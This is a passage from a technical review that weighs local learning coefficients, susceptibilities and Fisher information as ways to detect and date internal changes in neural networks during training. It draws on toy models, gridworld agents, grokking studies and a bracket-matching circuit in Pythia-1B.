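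The right-hand side involves only the posterior for the original data, so one can predict the response to new data from how the two losses vary together among draws already taken. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) illustrates the idea with a simulated magnet divided in two by a wall with a small gap. Elliott and Murfet could tell which side of the wall an atom was on from the random fluctuations of its spin and of the total spin in each half.

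For an attention head, $\phi$ is the rise in loss when only that head's weights vary. Its average, multiplied by $n\beta$, is the head's estimated rLLC, so the susceptibility is related to how fast the rLLC would change as the data change. The relation is loose, however, because $\phi$ still uses the loss on the original data, while an rLLC for the mixture would use the mixture's loss. Take a component with one weight, whose curvature is $\mu$ on the original data and $\mu'$ on the new data. Without localization,

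$$\chi = -\frac{\mu' - \mu}{2\mu\,(n\beta)^2}.$$

The susceptibility is negative if the new data constrain the weight more tightly than the original data, even though the exact rLLC is 1/2 on both. Susceptibilities, like finite-temperature estimates of the LLC, depend on sharpness as well as the number of constrained directions.

### Separating the induction circuit

The new data can be as narrow as a single token in its context. Baker and colleagues computed per-token susceptibilities for every head of the same small language model, using 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets. They interpret a value below the head's average as a sign that the head promotes the token, and a value above it as a sign that the head suppresses the token.

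They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation. The first component was nearly uniform across heads and explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It mostly distinguished the starts of words from their ends. The estimator may contribute to this shared pattern, because it computes $\langle\Delta L\rangle$ with all the model's weights varying, which adds a multiple of the same token-by-token values to every head.

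The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variance, but it separated the induction, previous-token and current-token heads from the multigram heads. On repeated sequences, the first group appeared to promote the expected continuation and the second to suppress it. The induction circuit stood out this way in all four training runs, so the small share of variance does not seem to be noise.

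The analysis did not use the known head types, which is encouraging for finding unknown mechanisms. But it describes the model at the end of training and does not date any changes. A second analysis covered 29 checkpoints and again separated the multigram heads from the induction heads, but Baker and colleagues used it to check the grouping, not to locate transitions.

For two heads and two datasets, they also compared per-token susceptibilities with ablation effects and found almost no correlation. They take this to mean that susceptibilities provide new information, but it could also mean that susceptibilities reflect something other than reorganization.

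Compute is another obstacle. Baker and colleagues report spending about \$5,000 on a single checkpoint of a model with 1.4 billion weights and 384 heads. At that price, 200 checkpoints would cost a million dollars, although they expect that measuring a fraction of the heads would be enough. They also used plain SGLD, with which Hitchcock and Hoogland had obtained inconsistent curves for single heads.

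### Internal change under a fixed policy

A detector of internal changes is most useful when behaviour stays the same. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) looked for such hidden changes in the gridworld network that steers a mouse toward cheese. They divided the network into six components and measured how each responded when a particular starting position became more common.

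The rLLCs alone showed where in the network some of the development took place. While the mouse moved up or left at random, the last two layers had the highest values. When it began heading for the corner, the image-processing layers had the highest values, as one would expect once the network needs to use the image.

After the mouse had learned to go straight to the cheese, the susceptibilities formed two clusters, one for the starting positions that the earlier corner-seeking policy had already handled well and one for the rest. As training continued, the clusters moved together and the spread of the susceptibilities shrank about sevenfold, while the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network at first handled the two groups of positions in partly different ways and then became simpler. As the one-weight example shows, a low susceptibility can also mean a tighter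 constraint, so there is some doubt about which group the network handled more simply.

To test whether such clusters reflect a real difference in processing, Elliott and colleagues trained 101 networks with the cheese equally likely to be anywhere. This task favours no direction, but early in the final phase the susceptibilities picked out one or two directions in 80 of the networks. The researchers then pushed the activations toward those for a mirrored scene until the mouse turned away from the cheese. In 76% of the 79 networks they could test, the push in the second fully connected layer had to be stronger for the directions that the susceptibilities had picked out.

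By the end of training, only 2 of 97 networks had directions that met the same criterion, yet the directions identified earlier were still harder to disrupt. This difference in processing had outlasted the signal, so using the susceptibilities to date its end would have given the wrong answer. Elliott and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether the change is a simplification, a reorganization that leaves complexity unchanged, or a general decline in all the measures. The experiment is evidence that the network keeps changing internally under a fixed policy, but not that susceptibilities can identify the kind of change.

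Another result suggests that susceptibilities may give early warning of a later change. During the first phase, a few starting positions with the cheese right next to the corner had unusually large susceptibilities, although the mouse could not yet reach the cheese from them. When Elliott and colleagues removed these positions from training, only 67% of networks eventually learned to go straight to the cheese, compared with 91% normally and 89% when they removed the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner. But a mouse that heads for the top-left corner ends up one step from the cheese in the first set of positions and far from it in the mirror-image set, so one might have guessed without any susceptibilities that the first set was important.

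Applying this to the reinforcement learning stage of a language model would take a lot of compute, because the model must generate new responses to estimate the regret for each draw of the weights. Reward models, which score those responses, are easier to study, and researchers have computed susceptibilities for one with 9 billion weights.

### A place, a kind of data and a moving background

A whole-model curve can at best indicate that something changed near step 600. An rLLC curve could narrow the change down to a particular head on chat prompts, and a claim of reorganization has to be that specific. If two heads exchanged roles, the whole-model LLC might not change, but the heads' own curves would swap. If fine-tuning redirected a head to new inputs, its rLLC might stay level on plain text and rise on chat prompts. A developer could then run ablations on a few heads at a few checkpoints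 instead of on all of them. However, 384 heads and ten datasets produce 3,840 curves, and if each had a 1% chance of a spurious jump near a given step, about 38 would show one.

A change in a head's rLLC does not always mean that the head itself changed, because the rLLC also depends on $u^*$, the rest of the network. Suppose $v$ is a weight in a head, $u$ is a later weight that multiplies the head's output, and the loss is $u^2v^2$. At $v = 0$, the exact rLLC of $v$ is 1/2 if $u$ is not zero and 0 if $u$ is zero. With the settings that Wang and colleagues used, the quadratic formula gives an estimate of 0.12 at $u = 1$ and 0.27 at $u = 2$, although $v$ is the same in both cases.

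A head's rLLC can also change because an earlier layer changed. The induction heads studied by Fittschen and colleagues depended on a signal from the first layer's MLP, so a change there could make the heads' weights irrelevant to the loss and lower their rLLCs. In fine-tuning, all the layers may change at once, so a jump in one head's curve may come from a change anywhere in the network.

This dependence can also help. In the chat models that dropped correct answers after a hint, the relevant change lay largely outside the query and output weights of the heads involved. An rLLC for those heads could still register the change, because the loss depends on the whole network. It would correctly show that the heads had become important on chat prompts, but it would not show that fine-tuning had altered their weights. To separate the effect of a head's own weights from that of the rest of the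 network, one can put the head's new weights into the old network, or its old weights into the new one, and recompute the rLLC. Researchers have measured, in a billion-parameter model, how much of the change comes from a head's own weights and how much from weights upstream and downstream.

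## When does the coefficient give false alarms or miss a change?

Most of the LLC curves described so far come from runs in which researchers already expected a change. They show that the coefficient can respond to a change, but a detector must also not respond when nothing relevant happens. A few experiments, all on small networks trained from scratch, address this more directly.

### A stress test on the toy model of superposition

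The LLC had an early success on the toy model of superposition, where Chen and colleagues saw the estimate rise each time training reached a new plateau. In 2026, an author on an online forum reported a less favourable test on the same kind of network, which compresses its inputs to two dimensions. The test was whether the LLC could detect a jump in effective rank, which measures how many dimensions the weights use and need not be a whole number. In a clear-cut run, effective rank stays near 1.81 for a while and then jumps to 2.00.

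Only about five of 20 runs that differed only in their seed produced this plateau and jump. In those runs, the LLC was consistently higher in the middle of the jump than at randomly chosen points of the same run. This is a success for the LLC, though the sample is small.

The author then varied the sparsity, which is the share of inputs that are zero. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network keeps exactly two features, one for each dimension, and the jump never happens. Yet the LLC drifted about three times as much as at 0.7, the setting of the 20 runs, so treating drift as a sign of a new mechanism would have given a false alarm. The LLC also missed the emergence of the features near step 700, well before the jump in rank, because the LLC effect accompanied only the jump.

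The author concludes that the LLC is useful only for confirming what other measures show, but one person's forum post about one tiny network is limited evidence for such a broad claim. Drift is not a change point, so we can't tell from the result whether the plateau method would have placed a boundary in the runs without a jump. Those networks still had to learn two features from random weights, so their LLC should have changed somewhat.

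The curvature of the loss may explain part of the threefold difference. Inputs are nonzero 70% of the time at a sparsity of 0.3 and 30% of the time at 0.7, so the loss is roughly 2.3 times as sensitive at 0.3 to the weights that handle a single input. When localization is strong, the estimate grows in proportion to curvature. The same problem would arise in fine-tuning, where new data can change the curvature before any mechanism changes.

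### Can free energy explain the timing?

A date from the LLC would be easier to trust if the theory also explained why the transition happened then. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), Lakkapragada tested a hypothesis borrowed from chemistry, that the time a network takes to move from one solution to another depends exponentially on the difference in free energy between them.

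In the first experiment, Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the possible sums, and only 168 grokked. For these, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC before and after the transition, calculated the change in free energy, and plotted it against the logarithm of the time between the two points. The fitted line sloped in the expected direction but explained little of the variation.

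The second experiment used 60 toy models of superposition, each trained for 4,500 steps. A transition was any stretch in which the smoothed loss fell by at least 10% of its total decrease. The line sloped in the opposite direction from the first experiment, and the slope changed sign again under a cruder detection method that skipped the smoothing. The result depended more on how transitions were detected than on the quantity meant to explain them, and Lakkapragada called the experiment inconclusive.

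Chemistry offers a reason to doubt the hypothesis, because the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference between the states. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating such barriers as future work. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) tested the barrier version of the hypothesis on a deep linear network with 170 weights and two features to learn. From random weights, the network learned both features within about 10 epochs. When they started it at a solution with only one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the other.

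They then varied the learning rate $\eta$ at a fixed batch size $B$. If noise in the gradient steps carries the network over the barrier, the average escape time $\tau$ should follow

$$\ln\tau = \ln\tau_0 + \frac{\Delta E}{T}, \qquad T \propto \frac{\eta}{B},$$

where $\Delta E$ is the effective height of the barrier and $T$ plays the role of temperature. The measured times fit this line very closely ($R^2 = 0.991$).

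The learning rate does not alter the loss surface, so both solutions kept the same LLC while the escape time changed. The LLCs of the two solutions therefore cannot determine when the transition happens. This network is linear and its trap was deliberate, but *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* also uses the LLC to rank solutions in nonlinear networks and attributes the timing to the optimizer.

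So the LLC might show a transition as it happens, but the theory gives little reason to expect it to predict one. It can also misdate a transition. In that study's average curve, the LLC peaked before the networks generalized and levelled off only after their accuracy had stopped changing. The plateau method would therefore place boundaries before and after the behavioural change, but not at it.

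### Boundaries that the analysis creates or hides

The stage boundaries that Hoogland and colleagues drew depend on several settings of the analysis, and simple examples show how much each can matter.

**Smoothing and tolerance.** Suppose the LLC rises by 0.5 from each checkpoint to the next, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. About 36% of these steps will then look like falls. A moving average over ten checkpoints reduces this to about one in 5,000. But if the LLC really falls by 0.5 per checkpoint for four consecutive checkpoints, the averaged curve still rises by at least 0.1 per checkpoint. Whether the rule marks a boundary there depends on whether the tolerance is above or below 0.1.

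Reusing the same random noise at every checkpoint doesn't remove the sampling error, because neighbouring checkpoints can share it. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the LLC estimates for the regression transformer with different noise, the standard deviation averaged 4.2 over training, while the LLC changed by only 3.56 in the whole of stage LR5. A boundary inside LR5 would therefore not be credible, although the one at its start still is, because it marks the end of a fall of 44. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues likewise draw no conclusions from possible further stages within LM5.

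**Logarithmic time.** Switching to a logarithmic time axis can move a pause in the LLC curve, but not a peak or trough, where the slope is zero on either axis. Suppose the slope per training step is proportional to $170{,}000 + (t - 1{,}000)^2$, so the curve is flattest at step 1,000. The slope against $\log t$ is $t$ times this, which has a local minimum at step 900. If the same fine-tuning run followed 500,000 steps of pretraining and the step count continued from there, the minimum would be within one step of fine-tuning step 1,000. The date of a pause in fine-tuning could therefore shift by 100 steps depending on where the count starts.

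Widely spaced checkpoints can make it impossible to tell whether the LLC peaked before or after a change in the model. Suppose a fine-tuning run of 2,000 steps has a checkpoint every 100. The LLC is highest at step 400, and ablating a certain head has no effect at step 400 but a clear one at step 500. The LLC could have peaked anywhere between steps 300 and 500, and the head could have become important anywhere between 400 and 500. Even if every estimate is exact, the apparent 100-step lead could be a lead of up to 200 steps or a lag of up to 100. With checkpoints every 20 steps, the same pattern would narrow this to a lead of up to 40 or a lag of up to 20, but sampling would take five times as much compute.

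Hoogland and colleagues saved the language model every 10 steps but mostly analysed every hundredth step. Dense saving lets researchers go back and fill in the curve around a suspicious point, but they would still miss a brief event that left no trace at the checkpoints they analysed first. In the later part of the regression run, the checkpoints were about 5,000 steps apart, so a change could have started and reversed between two of them.

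Checking many other measures for turning points near a stage boundary can produce matches by chance. The language model has stage boundaries at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. If a match means falling within a factor of 1.2 of any boundary, a turning point placed at random on a logarithmic scale between steps 100 and 50,000 would match 22% of the time. With ten independent measures, the chance of at least one match would be 92%, and the expected number of matches would be about two.

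Except for the induction circuit, then, the number to ask for is how many measures the researchers tried, including those that matched nothing.

The date of the matching event can also depend on a cutoff. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studies networks with about 12,000 weights and counts one as having grokked once its score passes 0.70. Because a cutoff can make a gradual change look sudden, the study repeats every count at 0.60 and 0.80. Researchers could vary the tolerance that defines a plateau in the same way, and report only the boundaries that appear at every setting.

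### Control runs

The most direct test for false alarms is to apply the same rule to runs without the transition. Lakkapragada had 332 runs in which the network never grokked, but estimated the LLC only for networks that did grok. We therefore don't know whether the LLC changed just as much without grokking.

The one-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues is a partial control because it has no induction circuit. Its LLC fell early, just before a bump in the loss, and the two-layer model showed the same sequence around LM3, so the sequence is not specific to the induction circuit.

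For a full count of false alarms, one has to look at a different signal. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), Wang, Ying and Kanamori followed the probabilities that small transformers gave to the right answers on 100 training examples. Their signal is the error of a linear model that tries to reproduce how these probabilities change over a short window. It rises when training stops following a simple pattern. They tested it on 17 new runs, of which five grokked and 12 did not:

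| Alarm rule | Grokking runs with an alarm | Other runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Error above 5 times its baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 |
| Above 10 times, in two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 |
| Above 20 times its baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 |

The middle rule, which was fixed in advance, raised ten alarms, six of them false. Its true alarms gave a median warning of 1,068 steps, but that figure alone would make the rule look like a better detector than the last column shows it to be. On another set of seeds, the same rule missed every grokking run. The samples are small, but no published LLC study described here includes a table like this one.

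Control runs need as much care as the main runs. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) planned to train networks on random labels to check whether continued training and weight decay could move its signal on their own. But the study never analysed these networks at the same epochs as the grokking runs, so the control could not test this and showed only that networks trained on random labels do not generalize. For fine-tuning, a suitable control might be further training on the original pretraining data, with the same optimizer, learning rate and checkpoints.

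The most common safeguard is to repeat the training run with several seeds, as the LLC studies of transformers, gridworld networks and grokking all did. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* describes a near-miss in which changing the number of processor threads at first seemed to cut the share of networks that grokked from 95% to 55%. It recommends treating a dramatic single run as a hypothesis to refute. This is fairly easy to do in fine-tuning, because repeating a run takes much less compute than in pretraining. Reports need to include the individual curves as well as the average, because averaging sudden jumps that happen at different times produces a curve that looks like a gradual rise.

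Comparing the boundaries with random ones takes less compute, since it requires no further training. Researchers would date the events independently, place the same number of boundaries at random thousands of times, and count how often these match the events as well as the real ones. The forum author's comparison with random points of the same run is a simple version of this. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) goes further, but for a different signal that measures how far the weights move along a single direction. It compares real training with random walks that take steps of the same length in random directions, and also with runs that lack weight decay. Hoogland and colleagues made no such comparison for their stage boundaries.

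### Only large changes?

Defenders of the method can reply that Hoogland and colleagues expected the whole-model curve to show only large changes and never claimed that their list of developments was complete. This is a fair answer to some of the misses, such as when the curve doesn't show a single head changing its role.

This reply works less well for the toy-model result, because in a network with two hidden dimensions, the emergence of the features is about as large a change as there could be. The reply also requires a measure of size that does not come from the LLC. Otherwise, every miss can be dismissed afterwards as too small to count. For example, one could decide in advance that a change is large if ablating the new mechanism raises the loss by some fixed amount.

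False alarms are a separate matter, because a detector for large changes should be less likely to respond when no large change occurs. If the reply is right, the whole-model curve is less useful for fine-tuning, where the changes are likely to be smaller.

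## Does the coefficient follow known circuits in a billion-parameter model?

LLC curves have matched known internal changes only in small networks, whereas developers fine-tune models with billions of weights. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) is the first paper to compare LLC estimates with a known circuit in a pretrained language model, Pythia-1B. Pythia-1B is an open model with about a billion weights and 154 public checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. The checkpoints cover pretraining from random weights, so the comparison is still not evidence about fine-tuning.

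### A circuit for matching brackets

The task was to continue strings of nested brackets. After "( [ ] (", for example, the next closing bracket has to be ")", because it must match the most recent bracket still open. A simple algorithm solves the task by keeping a list of open brackets, so researchers know what a network must track.

Pythia-1B only partially learned the task. At the end of training, its top prediction was right at 59.5% of the positions where a closing bracket came next. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also allowed. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

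The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. Ji and colleagues ablated each component, then restored components to an ablated model until it had recovered 80% of its original preference for the correct bracket. Using these results, attention patterns and other interventions, they identified a circuit of 26 components. The circuit encodes the tokens, updates the list of open brackets, looks up which type has to be closed, converts that type to a closing bracket and shapes the final prediction.

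To test the circuit, they removed the directions that represent the list from the outputs of the components that write it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. None of this used the LLC or any other measure of the loss surface, so the results are a fair standard for judging those measures.

### How far the usual sampler moves the weights

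The LLC describes the immediate neighbourhood of a checkpoint, so the sampler's draws should stay close to it, but SGLD's draws don't in a model of this size. Each step adds noise with variance $\epsilon$, the step size, so after $s$ steps the noise alone typically moves a weight by $\sqrt{\epsilon s}$, unless the localization pulls it back. With a step size of $2.5\times10^{-5}$ and 160 steps, this is 0.063, about 2.6 times the typical size of a weight in Pythia-1B's matrices.

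Ji and colleagues measured the movement directly for five components and for the whole model at four checkpoints, using two chains each. They also checked whether the predictions at the end of each chain were still nearly the same as the checkpoint's:

| Sampler settings | Median movement, in typical weight sizes | Chains that preserved the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| $n\beta = 1.77$, very weak localization | 4.76 | 0 of 48 |
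| $n\beta = 636$, $\gamma = 100$, $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 |
| $n\beta = 636$, $\gamma = 100$, $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 |
| $\gamma = 10^6$, $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 |

The settings in the first row come from their earlier sweep, and those in the middle two rows are standard for the usual software. With the first row's settings, the final model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to an average of 10.56 when the sampler varied all its weights. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.83, so the sampler was mostly measuring a network that no longer worked.

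The standard settings failed in a different way. Their stronger gradient term trained the model on the bracket strings, so the average loss fell below the checkpoint's and the LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases. At the smaller step size, the median estimate was −172. The same failure could occur in fine-tuning, where a pretrained model also starts far from a minimum of the loss on its new data.

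A more accurate sampler would not solve the problem, because under the localized posterior itself, a weight that the data do not constrain has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt\gamma$. At $\gamma = 100$ this is 0.1, or about four times the size of a typical weight. Reducing it to a twentieth of a typical weight would take a $\gamma$ of about 700,000. But the pull toward the checkpoint would then be much larger than the loss gradient, and the draws would reflect only the penalty on distance.

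### Draws that preserve the predictions

Ji and colleagues replaced the chain with a procedure that limits the movement explicitly. They also replaced the ordinary loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions to those of the altered model. This divergence is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. The procedure for one component is:

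1. Choose 128 random directions in the component's weights. Move along each in both senses, by a radius $r$ times the typical weight size in each matrix.
2. Keep a draw only if the predictions barely change. The divergence may be at most 0.02, the ordinary loss may change by at most 0.1 and accuracy by at most two percentage points. The draw must also pass at a half and a quarter of the distance.
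3. Give each remaining draw a weight of $e^{-\tau K}$, where $K$ is its divergence and $\tau$ plays the role of $n\beta$. The LLC estimate is $\tau$ times the weighted average of $K$.

Every draw passed for 99.96% of the examined component–checkpoint pairs at $r = 0.025$, but for only 52% at $r = 0.2$.

Within this region the loss is very nearly quadratic, so the earlier formula for a quadratic loss gives the estimate, with $\gamma = 1/r^2$. It is again a soft count of directions, but the curvatures are now the eigenvalues of the component's Fisher information matrix, and the threshold is $1/(\tau r^2)$. Reweighting works only for small $\tau$, because at large $\tau$ a few draws receive nearly all the weight. For larger values, Ji and colleagues estimated the eigenvalues numerically and put them into the formula. They compared four quantities with the ablation effects:

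- **Fisher trace.** The sum of all the curvatures, which determines how much a small random change to the component's weights alters the predictions on average. When $\tau r^2$ is below about 10, the LLC estimate is simply proportional to it.
- **Large-temperature count.** The value of the formula at $\tau r^2 = 10^6$, where each direction with a curvature well above one millionth adds about 1/2. (The name refers to the inverse temperature $\tau$.)
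- **Gain Fisher.** The curvature along a single direction, which turns the component's whole output up or down like a volume control.
- **Quartic part.** The amount by which the loss rises faster or slower than a parabola as the weights move further away.

A component with one weight, $\theta$, shows how the first two differ. The weight's trained value is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12s^2(\theta-1)^2$. Setting $\theta$ to zero raises the loss by $\tfrac12s^2$. If training increases $s$, the ablation effect and the trace grow as $s^2$, but the count stays near 1/2 once the curvature is well above the threshold. The count should therefore be mostly insensitive to strengthening, as a detector of reorganization should be.

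However, no single value of the count stands out in Pythia-1B. The count roughly quadruples with each tenfold increase in $\tau r^2$ between $10^4$ and $10^6$, because the curvatures are spread out with no gap between constrained and free directions. Beyond that range, it grows even faster. The LLC estimate never levels off at a value that could be taken as the exact LLC.

### Shared trends and individual components

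For each component, Ji and colleagues correlated the changes in each quantity from one checkpoint to the next with the changes in its ablation effect. They used ranks and adjusted for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. For every quantity except the trace, they also adjusted for the trace. The table gives medians over components:

| Quantity | All 144 | 26 in the circuit | 118 others | With the model-wide ablation trend |
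|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Large-temperature count | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Quartic part | −0.07 | 0.02 | −0.09 | not reported |

The trace's correlation was 0.51 and was positive for 97% of the components. The panel of components measured on a second set of strings gave a similar result. If the changes followed a bell curve, a correlation of this size would mean that the trace and the ablation effect were both above or both below their typical change about two thirds of the time.

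But the last column shows that a component's trace follows the median ablation effect across the model almost as well as it follows the component's own. The traces mostly rise and fall together, with a median rank correlation of 0.91 between pairs of components. They are not completely interchangeable, since a trace's correlation with the ablation effect of a random other component is only 0.26. Still, a jump in one head's trace mainly indicates that something happened in the model and gives little information about where.

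The gain Fisher is specific to its component and follows the ablation effect almost perfectly. This match is less impressive than it looks, because the gain Fisher measures the effect of turning a component's output down by a few per cent, which is a weak form of ablation. Its main advantage over ablation is that it doesn't require choosing a replacement value. Once Ji and colleagues adjusted for the gain Fisher, the trace had almost no remaining association with the ablation effect.

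The count is also fairly specific, but it hardly tracks ablation changes in the circuit's components, where a detector would need it most. It does track them in components outside the circuit. This difference holds among heads and among MLPs separately, so it does not come from the mix of component types. Ji and colleagues attribute the low correlation in the circuit to growth along directions that the data already constrained, as in the one-weight example. If they are right, the count correctly did not respond to strengthening. But the correlation would also be low if the count had failed to respond to reorganization, and they did not distinguish these two cases.

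The choice of units can also change the curves. Ji and colleagues measured movements relative to the size of the weights at the final checkpoint, and the trace of the third layer's MLP fell from 2.80 at the start of training to 0.51 at the end. When they used the size of the weights at each checkpoint instead, it rose from 0.125 to 0.506. Among the six checkpoints they list, the lowest value comes at step 8,000 with the first method and at step 2,000 with the second. The choice should matter less in fine-tuning, which usually changes the size of the weights much less than pretraining does.

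### From bracket strings to ordinary text

At the final checkpoint, components with higher LLC estimates tended to be the ones whose removal did more damage on bracket strings. The rank correlation between LLC estimate and damage was 0.64 over all components, 0.51 among heads and 0.80 among MLPs. These estimates used small displacements and a sampler that rejects some moves to correct its errors.

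On brackets in natural text, the overall correlation fell to 0.16, and among heads it was −0.18. The natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the bracket strings, and Ji and colleagues had not looked for a circuit in it. Still, the bracket circuit seems to matter in natural text, since removing the directions for open brackets lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%.

Using the same absolute displacement for every weight, instead of one relative to the typical weight in its matrix, raised the correlations to 0.86 on bracket strings and 0.56 on natural text. The exact LLC would be the same under either choice, but the estimates depend strongly on it, which is a reason for caution about both the high and the low correlations. For fine-tuning, the lower correlation on natural text suggests that a measurement validated on an artificial test may not work on the data a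 model will encounter.

### Whose weights changed?

Like an rLLC, a component's trace depends on the rest of the network as well as on its own weights. Ji and colleagues separated these influences by building hybrid models. For two neighbouring checkpoints in a sparser series, usually about 6,000 steps apart, they divided the weights into three groups:

- the component's own weights,
- the upstream weights, which are the token embedding and all earlier layers,
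- the downstream weights, which are the later layers and the rest of the component's own layer.

Ji and colleagues made eight models by taking each of the three groups from either the older or the newer checkpoint. They computed the trace in each model, then averaged the effect of updating each group over all possible orders of updating the three. This average is the group's Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint effect, and the three values add up exactly to the total change in the trace.

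Where the trace changed by more than 5%, the downstream weights accounted for 0.44 of the attributed change, the upstream weights for 0.35 and the component's own weights for 0.21. The contribution of the component's own weights had the same sign as the total in 49% of cases, which is about chance. The largest share usually came from downstream for heads and, in the large majority of cases, from upstream for MLPs.

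The traces also rose late in training. Changes in the upstream weights accounted for slightly more than 100% of a typical rise, while changes in the component's own weights would have lowered the trace. The hybrids are somewhat artificial because weights from different checkpoints don't fit together perfectly, and the loss shifted by up to 0.2 when Ji and colleagues combined them. But this mismatch is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the effects of the upstream weights and the component's own.

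A peak in one component's curve is therefore poor evidence that training altered that component. A developer could build the same hybrids from two fine-tuning checkpoints to find out which layers caused a jump. Some uses of LoRA update only a few layers, which would leave fewer possible causes.

### When components changed roles

Bracket matching also reorganized during pretraining, which gives a more direct test than the correlations do. The change was clearest in the eight heads of the first layer. At step 32,000, ablating all eight together lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, but the effects of ablating them one at a time added up to only 0.08, so the other heads could compensate for the loss of any one. By the end of training, the joint effect was 1.56 and the single effects added up to 1.33, so most of this redundancy had gone. The preference itself, measured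 on a separate set of strings, barely changed between the two steps, from 3.55 to 3.54.

The Fisher traces would not have revealed this, because changes in the sum of the eight traces followed changes in the sum of the single ablation effects (correlation 0.71) but not changes in the joint effect (correlation 0.03). Ji and colleagues give a two-weight example in which both kinds of single measurement fail. The output is $a + b - ab$, with $a = b = 1$. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. The squared error is $(a-1)^2(b-1)^2$, so each weight has an rLLC of 0 when the other is held at 1, although the two together have an LLC of 1/2.

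Measuring components jointly can help, but the signal was weak. At the end of training, the LLC estimate for the eight heads together was 5.8% below the sum of their separate estimates, as one would expect if the heads constrain some of the same outputs. Ji and colleagues also measured how changing one component's output alters the network's response to changes in another's. Across 43 pairs in the circuit, this measure correlated with the extra effect of ablating both components at 0.14 to 0.16 on new strings, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. From one checkpoint to the next, the correlation was below 0.1.

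Three heads in the eighth layer also changed roles, though the layer as a whole kept contributing. With two types of bracket, removing head 4 hurt performance at step 1,000, while removing head 5 or head 2 made little difference. At step 3,000, heads 5 and 2 were useful and head 4 was harmful. By step 32,000, only head 2 still helped.

All these dates come from ablation. Ji and colleagues report that an SGLD estimate for the first-layer heads also changed late in training, but the detailed comparison covered six checkpoints and used SGLD chains that moved the weights too far. They did not apply a rule for picking change points to any of their curves, so there is no count of hits, misses and false alarms, although the study has almost everything needed to make one.

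### Does the LLC add anything to Fisher information?

Close to the checkpoint, the local learning coefficient (LLC) adds almost no information beyond the Fisher trace, a measure of curvature. At the final checkpoint, the sampled LLC estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997 on bracket strings and 0.999 on natural text. At $\tau r^2 = 10^4$, where the estimate behaves more like a count, contributions other than curvature typically made up 0.03% of the estimate.

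Fisher information is also easier to compute. Suppose the model gives a token the probability $p$. Differentiating $-\log p$ twice with respect to one weight gives

$$-(\log p)'' = \bigl((\log p)'\bigr)^2 - \frac{p''}{p}.$$

If we average over tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, the last term vanishes because the probabilities always add up to one. This leaves the average squared gradient, which is the Fisher information. Its trace is never negative, and computing it requires no sampler or second derivatives. On real text, the Hessian of the loss equals the Fisher information only if the model's predictions match the data. Otherwise the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, and its trace is then only a signed average, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* points out.

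*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) already applies this identity to fine-tuning runs with around 100 million trainable weights, where the Hessian is far too large to write down. It uses the trace to measure how flat the loss surface is after fine-tuning, as a second signal beside the validation loss. The paper does not date internal changes, but it shows that the calculation is practical at this scale.

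The usual SGLD estimate does contain extra information, because its draws go much further. In the study by Ji and colleagues, it correlated at 0.50 with the quartic part. It also correlated at 0.46 with how accurately a linear probe could read the distance to the last open bracket from the model's activations, far more strongly than any local measurement did. But that second correlation was between levels over the course of training. It fell to 0.02 for changes from one checkpoint to the next, so the extra information was of no use for timing.

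The small-model results could be a reason to keep the LLC, since it separated stages and heads that the Hessian trace blurred. But the sampling chains in those experiments may also have moved the weights a long way. If so, the LLC's advantage came from the shape of the loss far from the checkpoint rather than from an accurate count of constrained directions. Such a measurement might be useful, but the theory of the LLC would not explain why. The theory still gives a reason to count curvatures as well as add them up, and the Fisher eigenvalues can be used for both. On the evidence from Pythia-1B, someone monitoring a fine-tuning run would lose little by computing those eigenvalues directly instead of running the sampler.

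Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model and one artificial task, and measured distance between weights in only one way. They also cannot determine what the exact LLC would add, because no setting they tried reached it.

### Complexity and compression

Other evidence from the Pythia models is more favourable to the SGLD estimate. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) asked whether checkpoints with a higher LLC are harder to compress. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 of pretraining.

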